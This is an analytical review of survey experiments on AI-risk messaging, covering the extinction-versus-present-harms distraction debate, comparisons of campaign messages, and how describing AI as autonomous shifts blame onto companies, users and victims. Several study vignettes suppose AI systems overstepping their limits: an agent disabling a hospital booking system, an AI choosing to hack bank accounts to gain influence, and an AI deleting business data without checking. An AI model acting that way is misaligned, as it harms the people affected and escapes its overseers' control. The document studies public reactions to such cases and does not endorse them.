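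However, the impact estimates from Study 2 and Study 3 are hard to reconcile. They differ by 0.53 points, and if the true effect were the same in both studies, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times. The gap is less surprising given that these two estimates differ the most of any pair in the table. Half of the Study 2 participants were British, and each participant rated a single immediate harm, whereas those in Study 3 were all American and rated the full list. Either difference might contribute to the gap.

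Even if the fall in impact ratings in Study 2 was real, it doesn't necessarily mean that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. After reading five headlines about the end of humanity, people might rate the impact of job losses lower by comparison without caring about them any less. The same study also found some sign that people thought immediate harms were more likely. If someone would otherwise have rated job losses 7 for likelihood and 7 for impact, the average changes would make those ratings 7.36 and 6.58. Their product, a crude measure of expected harm, would go from 49 to about 48.

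The paper's title is therefore about right for Study 3 but too strong for Study 2. The introduction and discussion make equally strong claims, but at the end of the results Hoes and Gilardi claim only that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. Hoes also told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. The evidence supports these two weaker statements well, and it rules out the crudest version of the hypothesis, in which people who read about extinction more or less forget about bias and job losses.

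A subtler form of distraction is harder to rule out with these questions. The theory is that risks compete for limited attention, but participants rated each harm separately and could give all of them a 10. Asking people to rank the risks, or to divide a fixed budget between them, would force them to choose. In the earlier studies, Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings by impact and by likelihood, as well as the importance of other social issues. They dropped these questions from Study 3, and the article's main text does not report the earlier results.

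### The policy questions

Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three studies. The four closest to policy were support for a petition for responsible AI development, willingness to sign a petition, support for AI governance and policies, and feelings toward AI. They added the last two in Study 2 and measured none of the four in Study 3.

Neither the article nor the press release reports results for any of these four. The appendix contains a version of the preregistered plan with further details, and the data are in Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so other researchers could calculate the effects. The published findings don't show whether extinction headlines increased support for regulation, and citing the paper as evidence either way would be a mistake.

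It would be especially useful to know whether the headlines affected petition signing, because signing takes a little effort and commits people more than a rating does. Any effect was probably small, since the headlines changed beliefs about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point, and many people who come to think AI is slightly more dangerous will not change their minds about regulating it.

Even a large effect on these questions would be weak evidence about support for punishment. A petition for responsible development seems precautionary, and a person can dislike AI without disliking anyone who makes it. The studies included no questions about fines, prison terms or sanctions, or about feelings towards particular companies or countries. They also did not test whether naming a culprit in a headline matters, though appraisal theory predicts that it increases anger.

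### Distraction outside the survey

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had once made the distraction argument. When the paper appeared, he praised it and admitted he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him distinguishing distraction in individuals' opinions, which the experiments tested, from distraction among the advocacy coalitions that influence policy. He thought events had not confirmed the second kind either. He argued that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, people who work on AI safety and people who work on AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

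Others regard the second question as unsettled. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the experiments count against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but notes that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Four of the speakers whose reasoning is analysed in *Why They Disagree* (2025) argued that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions and crowds out real concerns. Ratings from individual readers would hardly settle these claims about restrictions and public debate.

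News about bias or deepfakes could also distract people from extinction risk and make them take it less seriously. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that the paper's conclusion does not cover this. The experiments could test it because one group read headlines about present harms, but the regression estimates in the article cover only the extinction headlines.

Participants read five headlines on the same theme and answered straight away, which probably makes the measured effects larger than those of a single headline in an ordinary newspaper. But someone who reads such headlines every week for a year, or a whole book on the subject, may change their mind much more than these participants did. Distraction might also build up slowly, as people stop clicking on stories about biased software, and a survey lasting a few minutes would miss it.

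Prolific users are volunteers who are comfortable online, and balancing the sample for gender and ideology does not make it typical of the American or British public in other respects. This matters more for the average ratings than for the difference between groups. If Prolific users know more about AI than most people, the wider population might not rate immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe. If many participants had already heard the extinction argument, they may have learned little from the headlines.

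Hoes and Gilardi finished their fieldwork in June 2024, before the AI incidents of 2026. At that time, most readers could dismiss a headline about AI escaping human control as science fiction. Readers who have since seen news of real incidents may find such a headline more believable and react more strongly to it. But they may also already be more worried, in which case another headline would affect them less.

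## Campaign messages compared: fear, hope, jobs, children and extinction

Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines in a sober newspaper style, which changed beliefs about catastrophe only slightly. Campaign groups write to persuade, and their messages can frighten or encourage readers and focus on extinction or on more familiar concerns, such as jobs or children. Researchers have compared several such messages, but they mostly measured worry and support for precaution, not a wish to punish.

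### When fear leads to action

Campaigners often disagree about whether frightening people backfires. In 1992, the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed an answer, the extended parallel process model. According to this model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor, they ignore the warning. If it seems serious, they become afraid and judge whether there is a remedy that works and that they could carry out themselves. If they think there is, they try to reduce the danger (danger control). Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear (fear control), for example by deciding that the warning is exaggerated or by avoiding the subject.

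Suppose a town council writes to parents that the tap water contains lead, which can damage children's brains. Some parents will think the council is overreacting and throw the letter away. If the council adds that a cheap filter removes nearly all the lead, more parents will probably buy one. If it recommends the filter without explaining the danger, very few probably will.

Extinction by AI is a difficult case for campaigners because the threat is extreme and an individual reader can do very little about it. If the model is right, a warning that AI may kill everyone should work much better when it also describes a remedy, such as a law that could pass.

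### Fear, hope or both

A master's student at the University of Oxford compared fear and hope by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe because someone misused them or because nobody could control them. The fear article covered only these dangers. The hope article gave more space to promising work on reducing them, and the mixed article began with fear and ended with hope.

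The extended parallel process model favours the mixed article, which describes both a serious threat and ways of dealing with it.

| Outcome | What the model predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Mixed article highest, since readers without a remedy may deny the danger | Fear article highest, then mixed, then hope |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Mixed article highest | All three above the control group, with no significant differences between them |
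| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Mixed article highest | Fear article highest |
| Willingness to read or talk more about the risks | Mixed article highest | Small increases from the fear and hope articles |

The mixed article did not have the largest effect on any of these outcomes. The fear article did not backfire, even though it offered no remedy. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of its readers rated the existential risk at 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it at 1 was a third of the control group's.

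One result does fit the model. People were more likely to support a regulator if they believed regulation would be effective, and readers of the hope article believed this more. That may be why the hope article produced the highest average support for a regulator despite causing less fear, though its lead over the other two articles could easily be due to chance. Readers also found the fear article less credible. This could be a mild form of fear control, but a one-sided article may just be harder to believe.

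A defender of the model could object that the survey itself may have supplied the remedy missing from the fear article. Someone who finishes the article and then reads a question about a federal agency has just learned of a possible remedy, and supporting it takes no effort. A stricter test would tell only some readers about a remedy that works, then count how many readers did something more demanding than answer a question.

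The results for the pause are more useful to campaigners. Fear went with more support for a pause and hope with less, which makes sense, because a reader who thinks researchers are getting the danger under control has less reason to stop them. The same good news might help a campaign for a regulator but hurt one for a pause. Huddy and colleagues had found little evidence that anxious people want more protection against terrorism, but the two findings are compatible, because the fear article also raised perceived risk, which in the Huddy survey went with support for nearly every measure.

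There are reasons to be careful with these findings. Chance decided which article people read but not how afraid they felt, and people who already wanted a pause may have been readier to report fear. There was also only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the texts might explain the differences. The lack of a significant difference on regulation doesn't show that the articles were equally persuasive either. If each group had 300 people and answers on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.6, the standard error of the difference between two articles would be

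√(1.6²/300 + 1.6²/300) ≈ 0.13

and the experiment would usually miss a difference of less than a quarter of a point. The student also admitted to having tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

People who worry more about AI do not always support regulating it more. According to the student, Republicans saw more risk from AI but were less willing to regulate it. Messages can also change support for regulation without mentioning a catastrophe. In an online experiment on the environmental effects of AI, negative messages increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidizing AI-enabled technology, while positive messages did the opposite. It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. In a German experiment with 862 people, an article about progress in AI produced more trust in the technology than an article about its risks.

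The federal agency and the pause are both precautionary measures. The student's published results include no measure of support for penalties or hostility towards companies. Support for subsidies comes a little closer, since losing a subsidy costs a company money, but most people who oppose one are probably not trying to punish anyone.

### Ranking jobs, children and extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Its four authors came from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They accept that AI could cause human extinction and want a public movement that leads to laws against that danger.

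Researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States using maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff). Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

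A simple way to calculate a MaxDiff score is

score = (number of "most" choices − number of "least" choices) / number of appearances

The survey contained 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 message appearances, or about 3,540 for each message. If people picked a message as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 600 times, its score would be about 0.17.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to both leading themes. Those aged 25 to 34 preferred messages about inequality, while messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A message's theme mattered more than its technique, such as telling a story or appealing to consensus.

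Existential risk was the worst or second-worst performing theme in most groups, but it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. These results are less uniform than the paper's abstract, which calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". The Centre for Future Generations makes the same claim in *From catastrophic to concrete*, a web page about the paper.

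MaxDiff scores measure how compelling each message is relative to the others. Every question produces one "most" and one "least" choice, so the 18 scores average roughly zero, and some messages will score below zero even if all 18 would persuade people to sign a petition. The test shows that these extinction messages were less compelling than the ones about jobs. It had no control group and didn't measure what anyone did afterwards, so it can't show how many people, if any, extinction messages would mobilise.

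It is also unclear what respondents were choosing. Trippenbach and colleagues write that they looked for the messages most likely to make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative, but they describe a method in which respondents chose the most compelling message. A message can be compelling without prompting action, and the focus groups suggest that this is true of messages about jobs. Participants cared a great deal about employment but rarely connected it with political action, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. If that is typical, jobs, the highest-scoring theme, may be rather poor at mobilising people.

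Messages were grouped at random, so the test is good evidence that the 18 texts differ in appeal. Attributing those differences to theme requires assuming that the three messages on each theme are representative. That assumption can be shaky, because a single message can shift a theme's average. The mental health average rises to zero without one very unpopular message, about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt reality. Extinction might also have done better with different messages. A stronger design would randomly assign each person one message or none, then count how many in each group sign a real petition.

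### Why extinction messages may score badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth and so find a sudden AI takeover unrealistic, and they struggle to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

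The least convincing explanation is that people avoid reminders of death. It relies on terror management theory, whose best-known effect did not appear in large replications. It also fits poorly with the success of messages about children. Focus groups on that theme kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides were widely covered in connection with chatbots. If the explanation were right, those stories should have put people off too.

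Trippenbach and colleagues discuss another possible counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which influenced public opinion about nuclear war. They reply that people at the time knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many had lived through the bombing of other cities. The reply is a good one, but it suggests that extinction messages are unpersuasive because the threat is unfamiliar, rather than because they are about death. If so, they might become more persuasive as people see AI systems cause serious incidents.

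They also argue from recent history. The extinction warnings of 2023 received huge publicity, yet no mass movement followed, and Google searches for "AI extinction" remained rare. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply after Raine's death made the news in August 2025, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. Searches are real behaviour, which the MaxDiff test does not measure, but it is hard to know what drove them. Someone might search for "AI regulation" to find out what a politician has just proposed, for example. The extinction message also may not explain the lack of a mass movement. A Seismic Foundation survey in five countries in June 2025 found that AI as a whole ranked low among public priorities. Job losses and other societal harms had apparently not produced a mass movement either, although they had received far more coverage than extinction, at least in the articles that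 Allaham and colleagues collected.

### Longer arguments

A campaign message of one or two sentences leaves no room for an argument. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that most people will dismiss the phrase "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". The phrase is the title of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about extinction from AI.

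*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's opinions changed. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then had a 35-minute conversation with Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions for 13 minutes. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed both surveys.

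| Answers from the same 89 people | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability | 50% | 70% |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |
| Average confidence in their own estimate (1–5) | 2.72 | 3.02 |

The change in the median makes the event look more persuasive than it was. Respondents chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60%, which Kestin and Soares represented by their midpoints. If the middle respondent moves up one range, the median jumps from 50% to 70%, even if most people don't change their answers. Of the 89 respondents, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 chose a higher range and 6 chose a lower one. The mean rose by about 6 points.

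Kestin and Soares calculate a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for this rise. Among the 35 people who changed their answers, they compare the hypothesis that each had a 29 in 35 chance of moving up with the hypothesis that up and down were equally likely:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ / (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,700

This rules out luck fairly convincingly. But people who have listened to an author for an hour may also feel some pressure to agree with him, which would push answers up too. Kestin and Soares mention this problem. The polling was anonymous, which helps, though people still knew what the talk had argued. The speaker also co-wrote the paper, so he has an interest in the result.

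A control group would have made the cause clearer. If too many people had wanted to come, the organisers could have allocated seats by lottery and asked those who missed out the same questions at the same times. Any change in their answers would have come from something other than the talk, such as that day's news or thinking about the question a second time. Giving them an equally long lecture on another danger of AI would have been better still, because it would have separated the effect of the extinction argument from the effect of spending an evening on AI.

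The missing answers are another problem. Of the 129 people who completed the first survey, 40 have no matching second one, and bored or unconvinced listeners may have been less likely to complete it. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise among all 129 would be

6.4 × 89/129 ≈ 4.4 points

The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with a provocative title, and their median estimate was already 50% when they arrived. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%, though without the assumption that companies would carry on unimpeded. Other audiences might respond differently, although self-selection doesn't explain why the attendees' estimates rose, because the estimates come from the same people before and after. Anyone who found the title absurd or too frightening probably stayed at home, so the event can't show whether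 Trippenbach and colleagues are right about how the wider public reacts to the title.

Newcomers seemed to change their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them. However, people reported their earlier familiarity only after the event. Those who heard impressive new arguments from Soares might well have concluded that they had known little before, which would produce some of this pattern even if real newcomers were no easier to persuade.

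*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied human-like descriptions of AI, but it also tested long texts about risk on people who had not sought out the subject of extinction. A separate group on Prolific read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms. The researchers included the packet partly because earlier work by Palm and colleagues suggested that texts about risk can change how people see AI. They analysed answers from 97 readers.

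After reading, the Doomsday group had a more negative view of AI's effect on society, and the evidence for this change was overwhelming (a Bayes factor of about 147,000). They also became less confident that testing could make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of 37. The second result deserves more caution because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after, and did not vary which set came first, so some of the apparent drop could come from the questions. They had also randomly assigned other participants to read neutral packets. Those participants' answers could have served as a control, but Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers.

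If the loss of confidence in testing is real, it could be a problem for campaigners. According to the extended parallel process model, frightened people act when they believe in a remedy, and this packet may have weakened that belief. Readers might then give up on the problem or prefer a pause to more tests. The evidence on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive, which is odd given what they had just read.

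### Advertising in the 2026 midterm elections

Campaigns for the US midterm elections of November 2026 have shown AI messages to many more people than any of these studies did. Much of the money comes from super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Leading the Future, which wants rapid AI development and lighter regulation, still had $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). On the other side, Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety and is tied to three super PACs, had received $20 million from the AI company Anthropic.

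Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) describes some of the first advertisements. In Tennessee, Public First Action's advertisement supported Senator Marsha Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act and a bill for national AI rules. In Nebraska, an advertisement from the Republican PAC Defending Our Values supported Senator Pete Ricketts, who wants to restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips. At least one safety group put children's safety in its first advertisement, as Trippenbach and colleagues would have advised.

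Election results can't show whether such advertisements work. Well into the primary season, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won and one had lost. Public First Action had supported candidates in 11 races and lost one, the New York primary in which Leading the Future opposed its candidate, Alex Bores. Each group probably chose mostly candidates who were going to win anyway, since groups with such different aims are unlikely to have both been this persuasive. In July Axios reported that no candidate was clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

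A survey experiment could show whether the advertisements work, but there seem to be no public results for 2026. It should measure attitudes toward AI companies as well as candidates, because an advertisement could win support for a safety law and also make voters dislike the companies. The groups paying for the advertisements may not want that second effect, since OpenAI's Greg Brockman backs Leading the Future and Anthropic funds the other side.

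### Blame in campaign messages

Only Hou and colleagues measured anything close to blame. They described incidents in which AI caused harm and asked participants to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility. The Doomsday packet seems not to have changed how much responsibility readers assigned to developers, though the evidence for this is modest (about 3 to 1 in favour of no change).

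The incidents had little to do with the packet, though. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours. Reading that AI may soon be as powerful as nuclear weapons gives people no particular reason to change their minds about who should be held responsible for that mistake. They might still blame AI companies for putting humanity at risk, but the ranking would not show it. The study also had no question about punishment.

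Some earlier research included harsher measures than regulation. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested how texts and pictures affect opinions about developing, funding and banning AI. A ban could ruin an AI company, but it is still a precaution, so support for one is weak evidence of hostility.

Neither the MaxDiff test nor the Harvard survey measured hostility or support for punishment. This matters especially for the MaxDiff test, because the most compelling messages may also be the most likely to anger people. A story about a child who died after talking to a chatbot has a victim and a company that made the product. Appraisal theory, which links anger to having someone to blame, predicts more support for penalties after such a story than after a warning about extinction that names nobody. Messages about lost jobs might have a similar effect if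 readers blame AI companies rather than their own employers.

Some of this distrust already exists. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. One focus group participant in Illinois complained that rich people and "tech bros" see only dollar signs. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about children and jobs will lead to safety tests, independent audits, transparency rules and liability, which would also reduce catastrophic risks. They worry that campaigns might stop at symbolic bans or age limits for chatbots. Angry supporters might also want a particular company punished, but fining it would do little to make the others test their systems.

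The FrameWorks Institute, a research organisation that advises campaigners on language, recommends in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) that communicators move away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harms and explain how people can design AI to serve the public. If appraisal theory is right, leaving out corporate interests should produce less anger and less demand for penalties. Leaving out inevitability should help build support for remedies, since readers who think a harm is inevitable have no reason to support one.

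## Who is blamed when an AI is described as acting by itself

A journalist who writes that an AI "went rogue" makes the AI the subject of the sentence and can easily leave out the company that built it. Some researchers worry that such language protects companies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* gives the example of a self-driving car that crashes, where people who talk about the car's poor judgement may overlook its developers and operators. But people who learn that nobody could control a machine might also be angrier at whoever built it. Which reaction people have matters for punishment because, according to appraisal theory, anger depends on having someone to blame.

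### The same fatal advice in two wordings

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, compared two descriptions of a harmful chatbot. They randomly assigned 122 students at the University of South Carolina to read about the chatbot, Dr. A.I., either as an agent that does things or as an instrument that people use. In both versions, Dr. A.I. recommended a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people who followed the advice ended up in hospital, and one died. Families were preparing to sue the chatbot's maker, Health A.I.

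| Agent wording | Instrument wording |
|---|---|
| Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" accurate advice | Dr. A.I. "was designed to provide" accurate advice |
| The advice drew on "what it knew" about users | The advice drew on "the company's data" about users |
| Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure | The recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." |

An earlier experiment by Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky gave some reason to expect an effect. In it, a Mrs Smith reaches for a napkin and starts a fire. Readers blamed her more, and thought she should pay more, when they read that she toppled the candle than when they read that the candle toppled. Petersen and Almor predicted that agent wording would similarly move responsibility from the company to the AI. Students rated each party's responsibility on a scale up to 100. The last column of the table gives 95% intervals calculated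 from the published standard deviations.

| Average responsibility | Agent wording | Instrument wording | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.07 | 69.29 | +2.78 | −5 to 11 |
| AI | 49.89 | 49.14 | +0.75 | −12 to 13 |
| Patients | 42.82 | 42.09 | +0.73 | −9 to 10 |

Students held the company most responsible with either wording. They blamed it slightly more when the text described the AI as an agent, contrary to the prediction, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Yet Petersen and Almor report a significant effect in the predicted direction (p = 0.036) and conclude that agent wording makes people hold AI companies less responsible.

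### How one dataset can show opposite effects

The ratings clustered at a few values such as 50 and 100, so Petersen and Almor used a statistical model that considers only their order. That choice doesn't explain much of the contradiction, because the company's median rating was also slightly higher with agent wording (72 versus 71).

A better explanation is that the model allowed the effect of wording to depend on how much experience students said they had with AI. In such a model, the "main effect" of wording is not the average effect on everyone. It is usually the effect on people at the zero point of the experience scale, who in this case had almost no experience. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agent wording changes a student's rating of the company by

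−8 + 4.5 × ln(experience)

points. The rating falls by 8 points for a student whose experience is 1, rises by about 2 for a student at the actual median of 10, and rises by nearly 10 for a student at 50. The model would report a main effect of −8 even if the average across the class were slightly above zero.

This would reconcile the numbers with each other, but it contradicts Petersen and Almor's description of them. They report that agent wording protected the company more among experienced students, whereas in the example the protection fades and then reverses as experience increases. A mix-up over signs may explain the discrepancy. In their model of the AI's responsibility, the coefficient for wording was negative and the coefficient for its interaction with experience was positive. They took this to mean that agent wording made inexperienced students blame the AI more. The model for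 the company had the same two signs, but they took the negative coefficient to mean that agent wording reduced blame.

If the coefficients mean the same thing in both models, agent wording led inexperienced students to blame the company more and experienced students to blame it less. That would fit the averages, since most of the students had little experience. It would also contradict the conclusion that agent wording leads everyone to hold companies less responsible. The data are public, so another researcher could check this fairly quickly.

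The study would be weak evidence even without this problem. Petersen and Almor excluded 35 of their 157 recruits for not finishing or not remembering the story, and they chose their models by comparing how well several fitted the data, which tends to make p-values too low. They report a p-value of 0.036, but their test statistic gives 0.044, and neither would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the three ratings. They argue that the sample was large enough because the effect size barely changed over the last 15 participants, but 15 more students can't change an estimate based on more than 100 by much, whether or not it is accurate. The two versions also differ in content, since only the agent version tells students that the AI made an error.

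A larger experiment by Hou and colleagues found no effect of this kind. They gave 718 people articles about AI in either human-like or mechanical language. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how AI models "think", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The language made no clear difference to how readers ranked the responsibility of users, developers and AI systems for various harms, and the evidence favoured no effect for all three. However, the human-like language appeared in background articles and not in the descriptions of the harms, so wording might matter more in the report of an incident. Banks and Koban (2021), in *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors*, varied the explanations for a robot's morally ambiguous behaviour and found only limited effects on how responsible people held the robot. Describing an AI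 as acting by itself is probably not enough to shift much blame away from the company that made it.

### Stories about one case and stories about a trend

Journalists can also cover a single case or a wider trend, approaches that the political scientist Shanto Iyengar named episodic and thematic framing. FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) compares them to a telephoto lens and a wide-angle lens. In Iyengar's experiments on television news, viewers tended to hold the poor responsible for poverty after seeing a report about a particular poor person, but were more likely to blame the economy or the government after seeing a report on poverty as a general problem. Iyengar (1996), in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, argues that because television relies on episodic stories, viewers blame private actors for national problems and politicians escape scrutiny.

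Suppose a reporter covers only the six hours in which Meridale's agent disabled the hospital's booking system. Iyengar's work suggests that readers will look for someone in that story to blame, and Meridale is an obvious candidate. If the reporter instead describes how a dozen companies release agents with little testing and no inspections, more readers may blame the government for allowing it. The episodic story should then win more support for a campaign to fine Meridale, and the thematic one more support for a campaign to license every developer. This is an extrapolation, because Iyengar studied topics such as poverty, crime and terrorism, but not AI.

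An episodic story can also lead readers to blame the victim, as the reports on poor people did. The students who read about Dr. A.I., a product designed to give medical advice, rated the patients who followed its advice 42 out of 100 for responsibility.

*How Citizens Think about National Issues*, an earlier article on Iyengar's theory, distinguishes responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for dealing with it. Someone can think Meridale caused the outage and still expect the government to prevent the next one. A pollster who asks only who is "responsible" for harm from AI will mix up these two judgements, and the judgement about cause is more relevant to punishment.

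### What people do with blame when the AI chose for itself

Describing an AI as autonomous gives people information about what happened, while a change of grammar may not. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) asked 3,315 Americans about a legal offence in medicine or war. They randomly varied whether the offender was a human, a robot or an AI program, and whether the text called the offender "completely autonomous" or "supervised by a human".

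In one study, participants wanted to punish an autonomous machine more than a supervised one. When the machine was autonomous, they also wanted more punishment for everyone else connected with it, including the manufacturer, except for its supervisor, whom they wanted to punish less. Autonomy had a small effect on how much they wanted to punish the machine itself, accounting for about 1% of the variation in answers. The study predates ChatGPT, so many participants had probably never talked to a capable AI system.

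In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied the AI's autonomy in more detail. About 160 people read one of three versions of a story in which an AI makes money by hacking bank accounts, then rated how much the AI and its user were to blame, from 0 to 100.

| Who made the decisions | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
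| The user chose both the goal and the hacking | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose the hacking | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI chose both, in order to gain influence | 73.2 | 49.4 |

The user is blamed much less when the AI chooses its own methods. Giving the AI its own ambitions as well makes almost no further difference, even though an AI that seeks power is much closer to the scenario in an extinction frame. In another version, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. Participants considered the developer an important cause of the harm, and they then saw the user as less of a cause but did not see the AI as less of one. In these two experiments, the AI's independence reduced the blame on its user and its supervisor, but there is no sign that it did so for its developer.

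### The retribution gap

Many people want to punish an AI even though they think it would be pointless. In a study by Lima and colleagues, participants assigned machines an average punishment of 1.42 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 2.41 for humans who committed the same offence. But they mostly didn't believe that punishing a machine would deter it or count as retribution. They also opposed letting machines own assets, which a machine would need to pay a fine. They did think that a machine could learn from its mistakes, so some of them may have wanted the punishment to correct it. Results from a representative sample of 244 people were similar.

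The philosopher John Danaher had predicted a problem of this kind in 2016 and named it the retribution gap. His argument, as *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* and Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, summarise it, goes roughly like this:

1. When people see harm, they look for a culprit and want to punish them.
2. As robots and AI systems become more common and more autonomous, they will cause more harm.
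3. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it isn't a moral agent and can't suffer.
4. In some cases it would also be unjust to punish the makers or users, because they could not control or predict what the machine did.
5. People will then want a punishment that nobody deserves.

Danaher feared that people would punish someone innocent, or lose faith in the law if courts refused to punish anyone. Companies could also exploit confusion over who is responsible by blaming their machines. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) give the example of Air Canada, which tried to distance itself from false information its chatbot had given. The airline lost the case because the ruling held it responsible for the chatbot's answers, just as it was for anything else on its website.

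The fourth step is the most controversial. Several philosophers think that some human is always responsible, and that an apparent gap means only that people have not yet identified the culprit. Another objection is that people can learn to control their desire for retribution, as they do after natural disasters.

It is also unclear whether punishing a company would satisfy people who are angry at its AI. Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap" between what courts can do and what victims want, and cite the legal scholar Christina Mulligan's view that victims can't choose to be satisfied when someone else pays. People do sometimes pay to punish machines. In one experiment that Ungless and colleagues describe, a computer program cheated participants out of part of a shared fund, and participants gave up some of their own money so that the program would get less. They later acknowledged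 that money means nothing to a computer. Lima and colleagues suggest testing whether people want to punish an AI less once its manufacturer has paid, which would be useful for politicians to know because they can fine only the company.

### Who takes over the AI's share of the blame

Courts already face this problem in practice, because an AI cannot be a defendant. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in stories about accidental harm and divide 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked for a new division among the other three.

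In a story about a leaked manuscript, three participants started with the same division and ended up with different ones:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original division, the same for all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| New division, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| New division, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| New division, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

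Participant A transferred the AI's whole share to the company. Participant B increased the remaining shares in proportion, which raised the company's to 40/85, or about 47%. Participant C reduced the company's share and more than doubled the victim's, which in a real trial could cost the victim money.

In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user received a larger share of the blame once the AI was no longer an option. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as blame "leaking" away from the company. But that figure includes people like participant B, who didn't change their minds about how the humans and companies compared. The victim's or user's share grew more than proportionally in only 27% of the answers. Even that figure may be too high, because people often change their answers a little when asked the same question twice, and no group answered twice with the option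 of blaming the AI both times.

The jurors' explanations suggest that their views of the AI's independence also affect how much they blame the company. One juror gave an AI 65% of the fault for deleting a business's data without checking with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately because it was not directly involved. Another blamed the AI less because it was the company's job to teach it. A headline about a runaway agent could well help the company with the first juror, but the second might take it as evidence that the company had failed to teach the AI.

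The law can hold a company responsible for harm even when its AI is described as acting by itself. An employer is usually liable for harm that an employee does at work, even if the employee made the decision alone, and a court could hold a company liable for its AI in the same way. The European Union will apply strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, to AI products released from 9 December 2026.

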